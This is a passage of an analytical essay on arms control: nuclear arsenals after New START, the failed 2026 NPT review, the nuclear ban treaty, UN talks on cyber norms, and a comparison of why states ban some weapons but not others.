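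FAS estimates that, without limits, the United States could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and, realistically, 400 to 500 to its submarines. It also has up to 800 bombs and cruise missiles available for its bombers. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. Each arsenal could nearly double, but FAS considers a full build-up highly unlikely because money, staff and time are short, and a submarine whose missiles all carry the maximum load gives a president fewer options. Cost may now restrain both sides somewhat, as the treaty did, but less predictably.

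Diplomacy has moved slowly since. Trump called for three-way talks during Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, and the Kremlin described talks with Washington as "long overdue", according to The News International's *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?* (2026). In November the three governments were discussing a joint commitment to restrict artificial intelligence in nuclear arsenals, which would also remove no warheads, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026). After their leaders met, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds to speak of renewed nuclear arms control talks, according to Lenta.ru's *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному разоружению* (2026).

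### The third failed review

The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet about every five years to review it. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia blocked it in 2022 over a Ukrainian nuclear power station it had occupied. On 22 May 2026 the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, ended four weeks of talks without putting forward a final text. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites.

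The quarrel over Iran drew attention away from how the five recognised holders had already weakened the draft. They accused one another of cheating, building up their arsenals and obstructing talks, yet worked together to remove commitments to disarm. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), negotiators dropped the statement that extending the treaty indefinitely does not mean keeping the weapons indefinitely. They also dropped criticism of growing arsenals and references to a successor to New START. The remaining text called for "constructive dialogue" from the five.

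Downs and colleagues' argument predicts this neglect of Article VI. Other states did keep the language supporting the test ban, despite American opposition. Rivalry does not always make a review fail. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) notes that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to reach consensus in 1985, when their arsenals were close to their peak. In both 1985 and 2026, the holders shared an interest in stopping other states from getting the bomb, but in 2026 they could not agree on how to deal with a state suspected of wanting one.

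### A ban without the holders

States that had lost patience with Article VI wrote the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017, through the breakaway process described earlier. The treaty took effect in January 2021. Parties may not develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or allow another state to station them on their territory. It has 75 parties, and another 26 states have signed without ratifying.

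The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) shows that support for the treaty divides along alliance lines. All 54 African states back it in some way. Besides the nine states that hold nuclear weapons, 33 "umbrella" states rely on an ally's weapons for protection. Europe has 29 of these umbrella states and three-quarters of the treaty's opponents. Only five European states are parties: Austria, Ireland, Malta, San Marino and the Holy See. The Netherlands, which hosts American bombs, cast the only vote against the treaty in 2017.

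The nine nuclear-armed states rejected the treaty because their defence plans depend on the threat it forbids. They are also rivals, and any that disarmed first would face others that had not. A holder may join the treaty and then disarm under an agreed plan, but the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* notes that the text does not say which international body would verify this. The gap matters because a ban needs closer inspection than a cap. Still, better verification rules alone would probably not have changed any holder's mind, since none of the nine took part in the negotiations, where they could have asked for them.

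Supporters expect the stigma to work slowly. The Ban Monitor argues that each new party adds to the pressure and guarantees that it will never build a bomb or rely on another state's. For most parties the guarantee adds little, because they had already renounced the bomb in 1968 or later and had no nuclear ally. According to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, opponents say the ban is divisive and could undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty. There is little evidence of this in that treaty's review conferences. The 2015 conference failed two years before the ban existed, and the next two failed over Ukraine and Iran.

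The ban's first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, and all nine holders boycotted it. It closed on 4 December with a political declaration and nine decisions, all adopted by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). In the declaration, the parties attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts", according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). The most practical decision set up a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with governments and organisations offering help, but the parties postponed a trust fund to pay for that help.

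Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, told reporters that the conference was already influencing nuclear-armed states. Her two examples, reported in the Associated Press article *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (Daily Sitka Sentinel, 2026), were that Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and that France had widened compensation for the victims of its own. The timing is suggestive, but both countries' veterans had campaigned for decades, and neither step affects either country's warheads.

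Critics sympathetic to the ban worry more about the arsenals. *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a statement to the conference by Libby Flatoff of the Arms Control Association, credits the ban with strengthening norms against nuclear threats, use and testing. It also says that the ban has not put enough pressure on the holders, and urges the ban's members to press Washington, Moscow and Beijing to freeze their forces and return to talks. This advice implies that cuts will have to come from agreements among the holders themselves.

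South Africa, which presided over the conference, is the only state to have built nuclear weapons and then given them up. It ended its programme in 1989 and dismantled its six warheads. By then Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet threat was fading, and the white government could foresee handing over power. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and ratified the ban treaty in 2019, long after it had stopped needing nuclear weapons.

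## Cyber weapons and voluntary norms

The nuclear powers accepted caps that satellites and inspectors could check, but they have accepted no binding limit on cyber weapons. Governments have discussed the subject at the UN since 1998, and those talks produced eleven voluntary norms and, in 2026, a permanent forum for discussing them.

### From a proposed ban to eleven norms

In September 1998 Russia sent the General Assembly a draft resolution that would have asked governments whether to develop a legal ban on the most dangerous "information weapons". The text the Assembly adopted that December mentioned only "international principles". The United States was wary of the effort, and from 2005 to 2008 it cast the only vote against the annual resolution on the subject.

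Small groups of government experts did most of the negotiating. They met in private and issued a report only if every member agreed. The first group ended in 2005 without a report. *Global Cyber Security* (Meyer 2026), a history by an adviser to the Swiss organisation ICT4Peace, lists reports agreed by later groups in 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2021. In the 2013 report, experts from the United States, Russia and China accepted that international law applies in cyberspace. In 2015 they and their colleagues wrote the eleven norms.

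Most of the norms describe things states should do, such as protecting their own networks, helping others after an attack and reporting flaws in software. Three describe things states should not do:

- damage another country's critical infrastructure, in breach of international law;
- harm the emergency teams that respond to cyber incidents;
- knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations.

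The words "in breach of international law" allow attacks that the laws of war permit, and none of the norms mentions spying. Critical theorists would expect this, since the norms protect what leading states value without restricting their intelligence agencies. But Russia and China also agreed to the text, so the gaps served the interests of more than one side.

The next group failed in June 2017. Its members could not agree whether to state that the right of self-defence, the law of war and the right to take countermeasures apply to cyber operations. Cuba objected publicly that this would make cyberspace a theatre of war and let states answer a cyberattack with military force. Russia and China reportedly had similar objections. The American expert accused unnamed governments of wanting to act without constraints. Governments that wanted a new treaty were thus resisting existing law that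 the treaty's opponents insisted on applying. One likely reason for this resistance is that a state that expects to be accused of hacking does not want to give its accusers a recognised right to retaliate.

In 2018 the General Assembly set up two rival bodies. Russia proposed a working group open to every member, which the Assembly approved by 119 votes to 46, and the United States obtained another expert group. Both reported in 2021, and a second open working group then met until July 2025. Digital Watch, which tracks digital diplomacy, reports that France, the United States, Estonia and New Zealand tried to delete passages about developing new norms. It also reports complaints from other delegations that the draft final report had lost its references to the law of war while keeping a minority's proposals for binding conventions. The group adopted its report by consensus on 11 July 2025.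 The group's most practical result was a directory, running since May 2024, of officials whom governments can contact during a cyber incident.

### The permanent forum's first year

The working group's successor, the Global Mechanism, has no end date. It will hold a plenary every year and a review conference every five years, provisionally starting in 2031. Its mandate covers both how existing law applies and the "possible future elaboration of additional legally binding obligations if appropriate", so neither side has had to concede on whether new obligations are needed.

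The opening meeting in March 2026 ended without agreement on an agenda. Iran and Russia wanted the wording to follow the mandate exactly, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. Global Partners Digital (2026), a digital rights organisation, warned in April that the forum could stall if members treated consensus as unanimity.

The first plenary, held in New York from 20 to 24 July, adopted an agenda and confirmed two working groups, one on threats to critical infrastructure and the other on helping poorer states build the skills and institutions they need. Both groups hold their first meetings from 7 to 11 December. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* records a dispute over vetoes, which some states had used to keep out companies, universities and campaign groups. Britain regretted that specialists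 from the University of Exeter, who had helped write a handbook on the law of cyberspace, could not attend.

In the debate on international law on 22 July, the American delegate said that existing law was "fit for purpose" and that the United States would not support language suggesting a need for new obligations. The delegate called attempts to reopen the legal debate a "stalking horse for treaty-making", according to the United Nations transcript. Algeria answered that a binding instrument was needed because attacks are fast and attackers are hard to identify. Russia wanted to make the voluntary norms binding, and China called a Russian draft convention "a very good basis for discussion" (United Nations, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, 2026).

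### Two agreements that do not limit cyber weapons

People sometimes mistake two other agreements for cyber arms control. The General Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime in December 2024, after negotiations that Russia had proposed. Parties must criminalize hacking and online fraud and help one another collect electronic evidence. The convention does not restrict what armies and intelligence services do to foreign networks. Russia said that 78 states had signed it by July 2026.

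The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary group of 42 states, including the United States and Russia but not China, that coordinate their export controls on arms and sensitive technology. In 2013 the group added systems for creating, delivering or controlling "intrusion software" to its control list, mainly because companies were selling spying tools to repressive governments. The wording alarmed security researchers, who write and share similar code to find flaws before criminals do. In 2015 the American government proposed rules to apply the controls, but it withdrew them because of strong objections and sought a narrower text, which the group agreed on in 2017.

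| Agreement | What it covers | Legally binding? | Limits a state's own cyber operations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN norms, 2015 | Conduct of states | No | Yes, by voluntary commitment |
| UN cybercrime convention, 2024 | Crimes, and cooperation between police forces | Yes, for parties once 40 states have ratified it | No |
| Wassenaar controls, 2013 | Exports of systems that create, deliver or control intrusion software | No; each member applies its own export law | No |

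Iran argued in July that the cybercrime convention proves the need for new law, because governments would not have negotiated it if existing law were enough. The convention does show that states can agree on binding rules about computers. But a court can judge a defendant's conduct and intentions after the event, while governments in an arms treaty need assurance in advance that their rivals are not cheating.

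### The case that the technology prevents a treaty

Arms treaties usually list the items they control. *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control*, a study by the Stimson Center, an American think tank, notes that cyber weapons have no universally accepted definition, partly because much code becomes a weapon only when used in a particular way. Companies test their defences with tools that an attacker could also use. Banning these tools would therefore hurt defenders, and banning only those intended for attack would require proof of intent, as the laser protocol does.

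Cyber weapons are also hard to count, because a government can easily copy a program and hide it on any computer. Deleting a copy in front of inspectors doesn't prove that no others remain. In July, several delegations, including France, Japan and Brazil, said artificial intelligence was automating the discovery of software flaws and making attacks easier for those with fewer resources. If they are right, any inventory will go out of date even faster.

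Inspecting a cyber weapon can also make it useless, whereas a missile still works after an inspector has counted it. Many cyber weapons depend on a software flaw that the target does not know about, and an inspector who examined one could have the flaw repaired at home. The Stimson Center adds that inspections could reveal gaps in a state's own defences. This is an extreme form of the inspection problem in Coe and Vaynman's model.

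These arguments are strong against a ban on possessing cyber weapons but weaker against a ban on using them. The 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of poison gas, had no inspectors, and neither does the 1995 laser protocol. States could likewise adopt a binding rule against disabling hospitals or power grids in peacetime without opening any military networks to inspection.

A ban on use requires victims to work out who attacked them, and South Korea told the July meeting that anonymity, speed and technical complexity make this hard. It is still possible, and in February 2018 the United States and Britain publicly blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, destructive software that had spread around the world from Ukraine the year before. Russia denied it. Governments that make such accusations rarely publish all their evidence, because it often comes from spying, and no neutral body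 has the authority to settle the matter. Some researchers have proposed an independent consortium of experts to investigate attacks, but the Stimson Center says this has little political support.

### The case that power prevents a treaty

In 1999 the Pentagon's lawyers concluded that the United States had no particularly good reason to support new treaties in most areas of law that affected information operations. The country has since come to rely more on cyber operations. In 2018 the Pentagon adopted a strategy of "defend forward", or disrupting attackers at the source, often inside foreign networks, before they reach American ones. A general ban on entering other states' networks would make that strategy illegal and remove a main source of intelligence on who is attacking whom.

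Allies make similar claims. Britain told the July meeting that states "have the right to exercise cyber capabilities", subject to international law, as they do in other domains. China described the taboo on cyber warfare as broken, but asked major countries to use cyber technologies "with caution" during armed conflicts rather than renounce them.

Fear of attack could have pushed the United States toward a ban, since its economy and armed forces depend heavily on computer networks. A similar vulnerability helped turn the Pentagon against blinding lasers. But a ban on cyber weapons would help the United States only if its rivals complied, and Washington has never trusted them to do so.

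A promise that Washington did seek shows how a state may choose rules that it can easily follow. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking in order to help its own companies. The United States, which was threatening China with sanctions at the time, said it already refrained from such theft, so the promise required no change in its conduct. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. The agreement needed no definition of a cyber weapon and no inspectors, so the technology did not prevent a rule about conduct, but it did not ensure compliance either.

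### What Russia and China wanted to ban

Russia and China did not oppose a treaty, although both have large cyber forces, so reliance on a weapon does not by itself explain why powerful states refuse limits on it. Western governments have accused Russia of cutting off electricity in Ukraine, and the United States has accused China of hiding malicious software in American infrastructure. China denies this. Meyer believes states widely plant such software in rivals' power grids, transport controls and water systems, which means the norm on infrastructure has done little to restrain them.

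Part of the explanation is that the two sides wanted to outlaw different things. Western governments use "cybersecurity" to mean protecting computers and data. Russia's term, "international information security", also covers protecting a government from hostile information. A draft convention that Russia published in 2011 listed psychological campaigns meant to destabilise another country's society among the threats. In the same year, Russia and China proposed a code of conduct under which states would help curb the spread of information that undermined other countries' political stability. Western governments saw these proposals as seeking international support for censorship. The proposals would have restricted foreign broadcasters and campaigners, while leaving much of the Russian and Chinese cyber forces' work hard to detect.

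The United States and its allies wanted to protect infrastructure and commercial secrets while remaining free to spy and to carry out cyberattacks in wartime, and while keeping a right to respond to attacks. They also wanted explicit agreement that the law of war applies to cyber operations.

On some points, however, the sides disagree more about legal form than about content. A Russian association of information security experts wants an agreement that protects supply chains and prevents the spread of malicious software, according to NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Under one of the 2015 norms, states should already take reasonable steps towards both.

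Russia's position on compliance raises more doubt about its aims. In July its delegate said that states should have to provide evidence when they accuse one another of cyberattacks, and rejected any system in which some states report to others on how they apply the voluntary norms. Russia was willing to discuss a checklist only if it stayed truly voluntary. The rule on evidence would force accusers either to expose their intelligence sources or to stay silent. Without reporting as well, a treaty would be hard to enforce against a state that broke it secretly. A realist would see Russia as seeking advantage through arms control, as Maurer found the United States doing in its policy on missile defence. Russia may also sincerely fear American capabilities, and it could safely offer a treaty because it expected the United States to refuse.

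### The missing coalition

States without strong cyber forces are not united in support of a ban either. Cuba, Iran, Venezuela, Nicaragua and Algeria want a binding instrument or want to keep that option open. Ireland called new rules premature. Malawi said putting agreed law into practice mattered more than debating new obligations. According to a United Nations transcript of the previous day's debate, the Pacific island states asked for time to master the existing law first, and both they and the European Union gave applying the eleven norms priority over adding to them.

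Kiribati explained that the three members of its delegation handled its cybersecurity policy, incident response and legal work between them. Three years of negotiating the cybercrime convention had taken nearly all their capacity, and at the end "our networks at home were not one day better defended". *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026) counts only 37 states that have published their own position on how that law applies, although the European Union counts more than 100 if regional positions are included.

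This differs from the history of landmines and cluster munitions, where Canada and Norway found dozens of governments ready to adopt a ban without the major powers. A General Assembly majority could open similar talks on cyber weapons, and the United States could not veto them. France told the July meeting that only a few states see new binding rules as a priority. American opposition therefore cannot fully explain the lack of a treaty. Allies may have persuaded many smaller states, or earlier talks may have worn them down, but few of them clearly understand what a ban would forbid, and no campaign has explained it to them.

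Nothing here contradicts the reliance version of the claim, but that is only weak support for it. The three major powers use cyber operations and none is bound by a ban, but the same would be true if they were eager for a verified ban and could not design one. The ban on blinding lasers suggests that poor verification does not prevent a ban when armies can do without the weapon. But secret access to an enemy's power grid might matter far more in a war than a few hidden lasers, so governments have more reason to worry about cheating on a cyber ban.

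American officials are much more willing to name foreign hackers than they were in 1998, but they are no more willing to sign a treaty. This is weak evidence that power, or at least distrust, explains their refusal. The evidence would be much stronger if an independent body could reliably identify attackers and the United States, Russia and China still refused a narrow rule, such as one protecting hospitals in peacetime.

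## Which features of a weapon go with a ban

Cyber weapons are hard to inspect, and the major powers also rely on them, so their history alone cannot show which feature keeps them out of a treaty. Comparing them with weapons that have only one of these features can help separate the two. Adding chemical weapons, biological weapons, submarines and bombing from the air widens the comparison from five weapons to nine. In the twentieth century, governments agreed on a ban with inspectors for chemical weapons, a ban without inspectors for biological weapons, and rules for submarines and bombers that collapsed in the Second World War.

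### Gas, germs, submarines and bombers

The 1899 ban covered gas only when a projectile released it. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand, and Germany denied breaking the rule. Both sides were soon firing gas shells. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, estimate that gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 per cent of the war's dead, and note that it killed few soldiers who had protective gear.

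The 1925 Geneva Protocol forbids the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their possession, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind. In the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas but hardly used any in battle. Britain planned to use gas against captured ports if Germany invaded, but expected explosive bombs to work better on the beaches.

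The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, also forbids parties to make, keep or transfer the weapons, and obliges them to destroy their stocks under inspection. Talks had begun in 1980. Western governments insisted on compulsory inspections, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987. Negotiators then had to reassure chemical companies and armies that inspections would not expose unrelated secrets. The final rules let inspectors demand access to any site, but the host may lock away data and cover sensitive equipment. In 1990, during the talks, Washington and Moscow agreed to stop making chemical weapons and to destroy most of their stocks. The United States destroyed the last of its declared stock in July 2023. Inspection did not stop Syria from using gas after it joined.

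The United States renounced its germ weapons in 1969, and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned developing, making or stockpiling such weapons. The text does not mention use, but the parties confirmed in 1996 that they regard use as forbidden too. The convention has no inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain that negotiators left inspections out because the Soviet Union would have found them too intrusive, and that American officials thought Moscow had little reason to cheat. But the Soviet Union was building a new generation of germ weapons as it joined, and its secret programme ran into the 1990s. An attempt to add inspections, which biotechnology companies strongly opposed, failed in the early 2000s.

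Submarines had difficulty following the old law of naval war, which required a warship to stop a merchant ship, search it and put its crew in safety before sinking it. A submarine is easy to ram or shell once it surfaces, and it has no room for another ship's crew. German submarines mostly followed the rule at the start of the First World War. But Britain armed its merchant ships and told captains to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. Germany restrained its submarines on and off for two years, then began unrestricted attacks in 1917.

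At conferences in 1922 and 1930, Britain, whose surface fleet had the most to lose, proposed abolishing submarines. France opposed the idea in 1922 and Japan in 1930. The public was on Britain's side. In 1922 the American delegation received 400,000 letters and telegrams asking for restraints and 4,000 supporting free use, according to Watts. In agreements of 1930 and 1936, the naval powers compromised by applying the old rule for surface ships to submarines. No major navy obeyed it in the Second World War. Hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

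Lawyers meeting at The Hague drafted rules in 1923 against air raids meant to terrorise civilians, but governments never adopted them. In 1938 the League of Nations unanimously condemned the deliberate bombing of civilians. When war broke out in September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the belligerents to spare civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany bombed Polish cities anyway, and Poland could do little in return. Germany held back against Britain, which could retaliate, until August 1940, when lost German crews hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler ordered mass raids on British cities.

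### Nine weapons side by side

Reliance changes over time, so each row below refers to a particular set of talks. For submarines and bombing, "major powers" means the leading military powers between the world wars, such as Britain, France, Germany, Japan and the United States. A question mark means the evidence is thin or divided.

| Weapon and talks | Did the major powers hold it? | Few holders? | Did the major powers rely on it? | Good substitutes? | Easy to verify? | Stigma at the time | Outcome |
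|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, 1980–92 | Yes | Yes? | No? | Yes | No | Strong | Ban that includes the major powers |
| Biological weapons, 1969–72 | Soviet Union only? | Yes? | No? | Yes | No | Strong | Ban that includes the major powers |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Barely | Yes | No | Yes | No | Some | Ban that includes the major powers |
| Landmines, 1996–97 | Yes | No | Yes? | Partly | No | Strong | Ban without the major powers |
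| Cluster munitions, 2007–08 | Yes | No | Yes? | Partly | No | Some | Ban without the major powers |
| Nuclear weapons, 1965–68 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Strong? | Unequal limits |
| Cyber weapons, 1998–2026 | Yes | No? | Yes | Few | No | Weak | No binding limit |
| Submarines, 1921–36 | Yes | No | Yes, except Britain? | Few | Yes | Strong | Rules on use, which failed |
| Bombing of cities, 1922–38 | Yes | No | Yes? | Few | Yes | Strong | Draft rules and pledges, which failed |

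Possession is the easiest feature to code. Only the United States and China had blinding lasers close to finished form. It is unclear whether China had biological weapons, because its past programme remains obscure. Counting holders is harder, because governments hide such weapons. Eight parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared stockpiles, so the number of states with chemical weapons was probably small. The number with biological weapons is a guess, and the number with cyber weapons depends on how much skill a state needs to count as a holder.

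The evidence on reliance is uneven. The best of it comes from before the talks or early in them: American war plans built around nuclear weapons, the US Army's admission that it had no doctrine for laser weapons, and the US decision to abandon germ weapons three years before the treaty. Cluster munitions get a question mark because a State Department official called them essential before the Dublin conference, but American forces have hardly used them since. Landmines get one because retired American generals disputed the Pentagon's case for them, and because Russia's and China's reliance is inferred from their long borders and large stocks. Chemical weapons get one because the United States was still making new chemical shells in the late 1980s, so some of its officers presumably wanted them.

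With bombing, the doubt is about attacks on cities. Every large army relied on aircraft, and Britain had built its air strategy around long-range bombers, but Scharre and Lamberth find no evidence that British or German leaders expected raids on cities to bring a quick surrender.

The definition of reliance already takes substitutes into account, so agreement between those two columns is not extra evidence. A rifle could replace a blinding laser, and high explosive could replace gas for most purposes. Ordinary shells can replace cluster munitions only while supplies last, and mines have only partial substitutes. Weaker navies had no other way past the British fleet, and no other weapon deters an enemy as nuclear weapons do.

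Bans were easiest to verify for submarines, which spies could count in shipyards, and for air raids, which nobody could hide. A mine, a laser, a germ culture or a computer program is easy to conceal. Inspectors can account for nuclear material, but only if a government lets them in. The stigma entries are based on campaigns, resolutions and public protest at the time of the talks. The entry for nuclear weapons is doubtful because the revulsion against using them was still growing in the 1960s.

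### What the comparison rules out

The major powers held nearly all of these weapons, yet the outcomes range from a worldwide ban with inspections to no limit at all. So possession by major powers does not decide whether a weapon escapes a ban.

Rarity fits the outcomes better, but in the opposite direction from the few-holders version of the claim. The major powers accepted bans on three of the four weapons that probably had few holders, including blinding lasers, and on none of the five common ones. Scharre and Lamberth plausibly suggest that a limit needs fewer signatures to work when fewer states have the weapon. Nuclear weapons are the exception, and of the four rare weapons they are the one that holders rely on most.

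Easier verification did not go with a ban either. States banned germ weapons and blinding lasers, which are among the hardest to observe, but not submarines and bombers, which were the easiest. Verification matters more for the kind of limit states choose than for whether they ban a weapon. In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan capped the total tonnage of their submarines, a limit each could check by watching the others' shipyards.

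Stigma was present in every case except cyber weapons, so it alone does not explain why states gave up some weapons and kept others. It may still be necessary for a ban, because governments do not spend years negotiating over weapons that nobody objects to. The lack of revulsion against cyber weapons may help explain why no campaign has formed against them.

Of the features compared, how much the major powers relied on a weapon best matches whether they accepted a ban on it. They accepted bans on the three of the nine weapons they relied on least, but no lasting ban on nuclear weapons, cyber weapons, submarines or bombers. Other states wrote bans on landmines and cluster munitions without the major powers, whose reliance on those weapons was real but disputed.

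States abandoned the 1899 balloon ban once aircraft improved. This comparison within a single weapon is more convincing than one between different weapons, because the weapon became more useful while its horror stayed roughly constant.

### Cases that break the rule

Four cases strain the reliance version of the claim, in different ways.

The United States refused to join the landmine ban even though, apart from its mixed systems, it seldom used the weapon. A state may therefore refuse to ban even a weapon it rarely relies on.

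The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention while expanding the programme it had promised to end. It plainly wanted biological weapons, though how far its war plans depended on them is unclear. It risked little by joining because nobody could check whether it complied. Whether a government signs a treaty without inspectors is therefore weak evidence of how much it relies on the weapon, since a government that needs the weapon can refuse to sign or can sign and cheat.

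The submarine rules failed in a similar way, though more openly. Britain, Germany and Japan all accepted the 1936 text, which would have made submarines almost useless against merchant shipping, and all three broke it. A defender of the reliance version can reply that a promise about a future war is easy to make in peacetime. That is fair, but it broadens the claim from "will not consent" to "will not consent, or will not comply", which is harder to prove wrong. The broader claim is also better supported, because it covers whether states follow the rules in war, which is what matters to the people on merchant ships.

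Chemical weapons come closest to a counterexample. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the mere threat of gas forces an enemy to fight in masks, which slows troops and spoils their aim. If military value were all that mattered, they argue, far more armies would use it. Fear of retaliation is part of the reason they don't. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, they cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that one side's violation of the laws of war almost always led to violations by the other. But fear of retaliation does not explain why states destroyed their stocks, which had been their means of retaliating.

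Whether a weapon can be replaced explains bans better than whether it is useful. Police forces prefer expanding bullets because they stop a person more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander. Armies have mostly respected the 1899 ban on them anyway, since ordinary bullets do the job well enough. Gas was also useful but replaceable. By 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union could deter a chemical attack with nuclear weapons and strong conventional forces, so they could give up gas and lose little.

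### Wounds, clear lines and civilian uses

Published comparisons of weapons point to other features that might explain the outcomes. Watts, a law professor and US Army reserve lawyer, traced the legal history of thirteen weapons or families of weapons, from poison and the crossbow to nuclear arms. From these histories he drew six criteria, by judgement and not by scoring:

- *Effectiveness*: states resist limits on weapons that reach targets nothing else can reach, or that can decide a war.
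- *Novelty*: the record is mixed, because states have accepted limits on some new weapons and refused them on others.
- *Deployment*: a weapon already in wide service resists a ban, though states sometimes accept rules on its use.
- *Medical compatibility*: weapons resist regulation when field hospitals can treat the wounds they cause.
- *Disruptiveness*: attempts by leading powers to outlaw weapons that threaten their position nearly always fail.
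- *Notoriety*: public disapproval makes regulation easier.

Effectiveness and deployment overlap with reliance, but medical compatibility is a rival explanation. Gas, germs and blinding lasers cause injuries that army doctors struggle to treat, and the major powers accepted bans on all three. Mines, cluster munitions, torpedoes and bombs mostly cause blast and fragment wounds, and the major powers accepted no lasting ban on any of them. Medical compatibility fits these seven weapons as well as reliance does. Nuclear weapons favor reliance as the explanation, because their holders keep them even though no field hospital could cope with the burns and radiation sickness they cause.

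Watts admits that politics, culture, timing and personalities may matter more than any feature of the weapon. He also gives his criteria no weights, which makes it easy to find one that fits a known result. By his reasoning, poison should resist regulation because it is so good at disrupting a state through assassination. He explains the ancient ban on it by suggesting that poison disrupts politics more than it disrupts battles. That may be true, but he came up with this explanation after seeing that the case did not fit.

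Scharre and Lamberth, writing for a Washington defence think tank, compared case histories from antiquity to the 2000s. They count a limit as a success if it restrained conduct, whether or not anyone signed a treaty. In their account, success depends on whether states want control and whether control is workable. States weigh a weapon's military value against its horror in deciding whether they want control. Control is more workable when the forbidden act is clear, armies can avoid it, rivals can see breaches and few states need to agree. Like Watts and Rebecca Crootof, another legal scholar whose work they draw on, they treat military value as the most important factor.

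Their most original argument is that clear rules are easier to keep. Following the economist Thomas Schelling, they note that "no gas" was a rule nobody could misunderstand. Commanders could also enforce it by locking gas in central depots. But "no bombing of civilians" was a matter of degree, and crews who could not find their targets broke it by accident. They infer that total bans on submarines and bombers might have held where rules on their use failed.

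Simplicity explains why states comply with a ban better than it explains why they agree to one. Britain twice proposed a total ban on submarines, and states that needed submarines rejected it. If states accept simple, total bans mainly on weapons they don't need, then low reliance explains some of the success that Scharre and Lamberth attribute to simplicity. A similar doubt applies to their later observation that bans are easier before armies have built a weapon into their defences, because their examples include nuclear weapons on the seabed and military bases on the moon, which no army urgently needed.

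Vaynman and Volpe ask how closely a weapon resembles civilian technology. They set out to cover every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapons platform since about 1760, and checked their list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. The list has 24 technologies. Five changed character over time and are counted twice, which makes 29 cases.

They coded each case on two features. *Distinguishability* is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian versions, judging by appearance, production, deployment and the speed of conversion. *Integration* is how widely and cheaply armed forces and the economy use the technology. When military and civilian versions look alike, verifying a treaty takes closer inspection. Inspectors also see more secrets unrelated to the treaty when the technology is widely used. This argument extends the inspection problem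 in Coe and Vaynman's bargaining model.

| Can outsiders tell military from civilian versions? | How widely is it used? | Cases | Examples | What Vaynman and Volpe found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Narrowly | 2 | Long-range missiles after 1970 | Few technical obstacles to agreement |
| No | Narrowly, at least by armed forces | 6 | Nuclear and chemical weapons | Agreements with a narrow scope or intrusive inspections |
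| Yes | Widely | 16 | Warships, landmines, lasers | Agreements that states check from outside or through restricted inspections |
| No | Widely | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology | Almost no agreements |

Long-range missiles illustrate the theory. In 1962 American analysts noted that the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as its missiles. Washington therefore wanted to inspect space centres as part of a freeze on missiles, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos that looked nothing like a space centre, and the Americans dropped the demand. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites for the 1972 agreement. Vaynman and Volpe add that satellites could monitor the missiles only because missile sites now looked different from space centres.

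Biological weapons are a harder case for their theory. It predicts almost no agreement on a technology that is so widespread and whose military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart, yet states signed the 1972 convention. They rate the case as moderate support because the treaty had no inspectors and the Soviet Union violated it. But the test is not very strict if both the absence of a treaty and a weak treaty count as support.

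Their theory concerns the obstacles to designing a limit, other things being equal, and is not meant to predict which governments will want one. Comparing weapons within one of their groups helps test the role of reliance, because those weapons have roughly the same relation to civilian technology. Landmines, which they code under conventional explosives, and lasers are in the same group, but the major powers joined only the laser ban. Nuclear and chemical weapons also share a group, and the major powers gave up only the chemical ones. In both pairs, the major powers relied more on the weapon they kept, as the claim predicts.

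### How much nine weapons can prove

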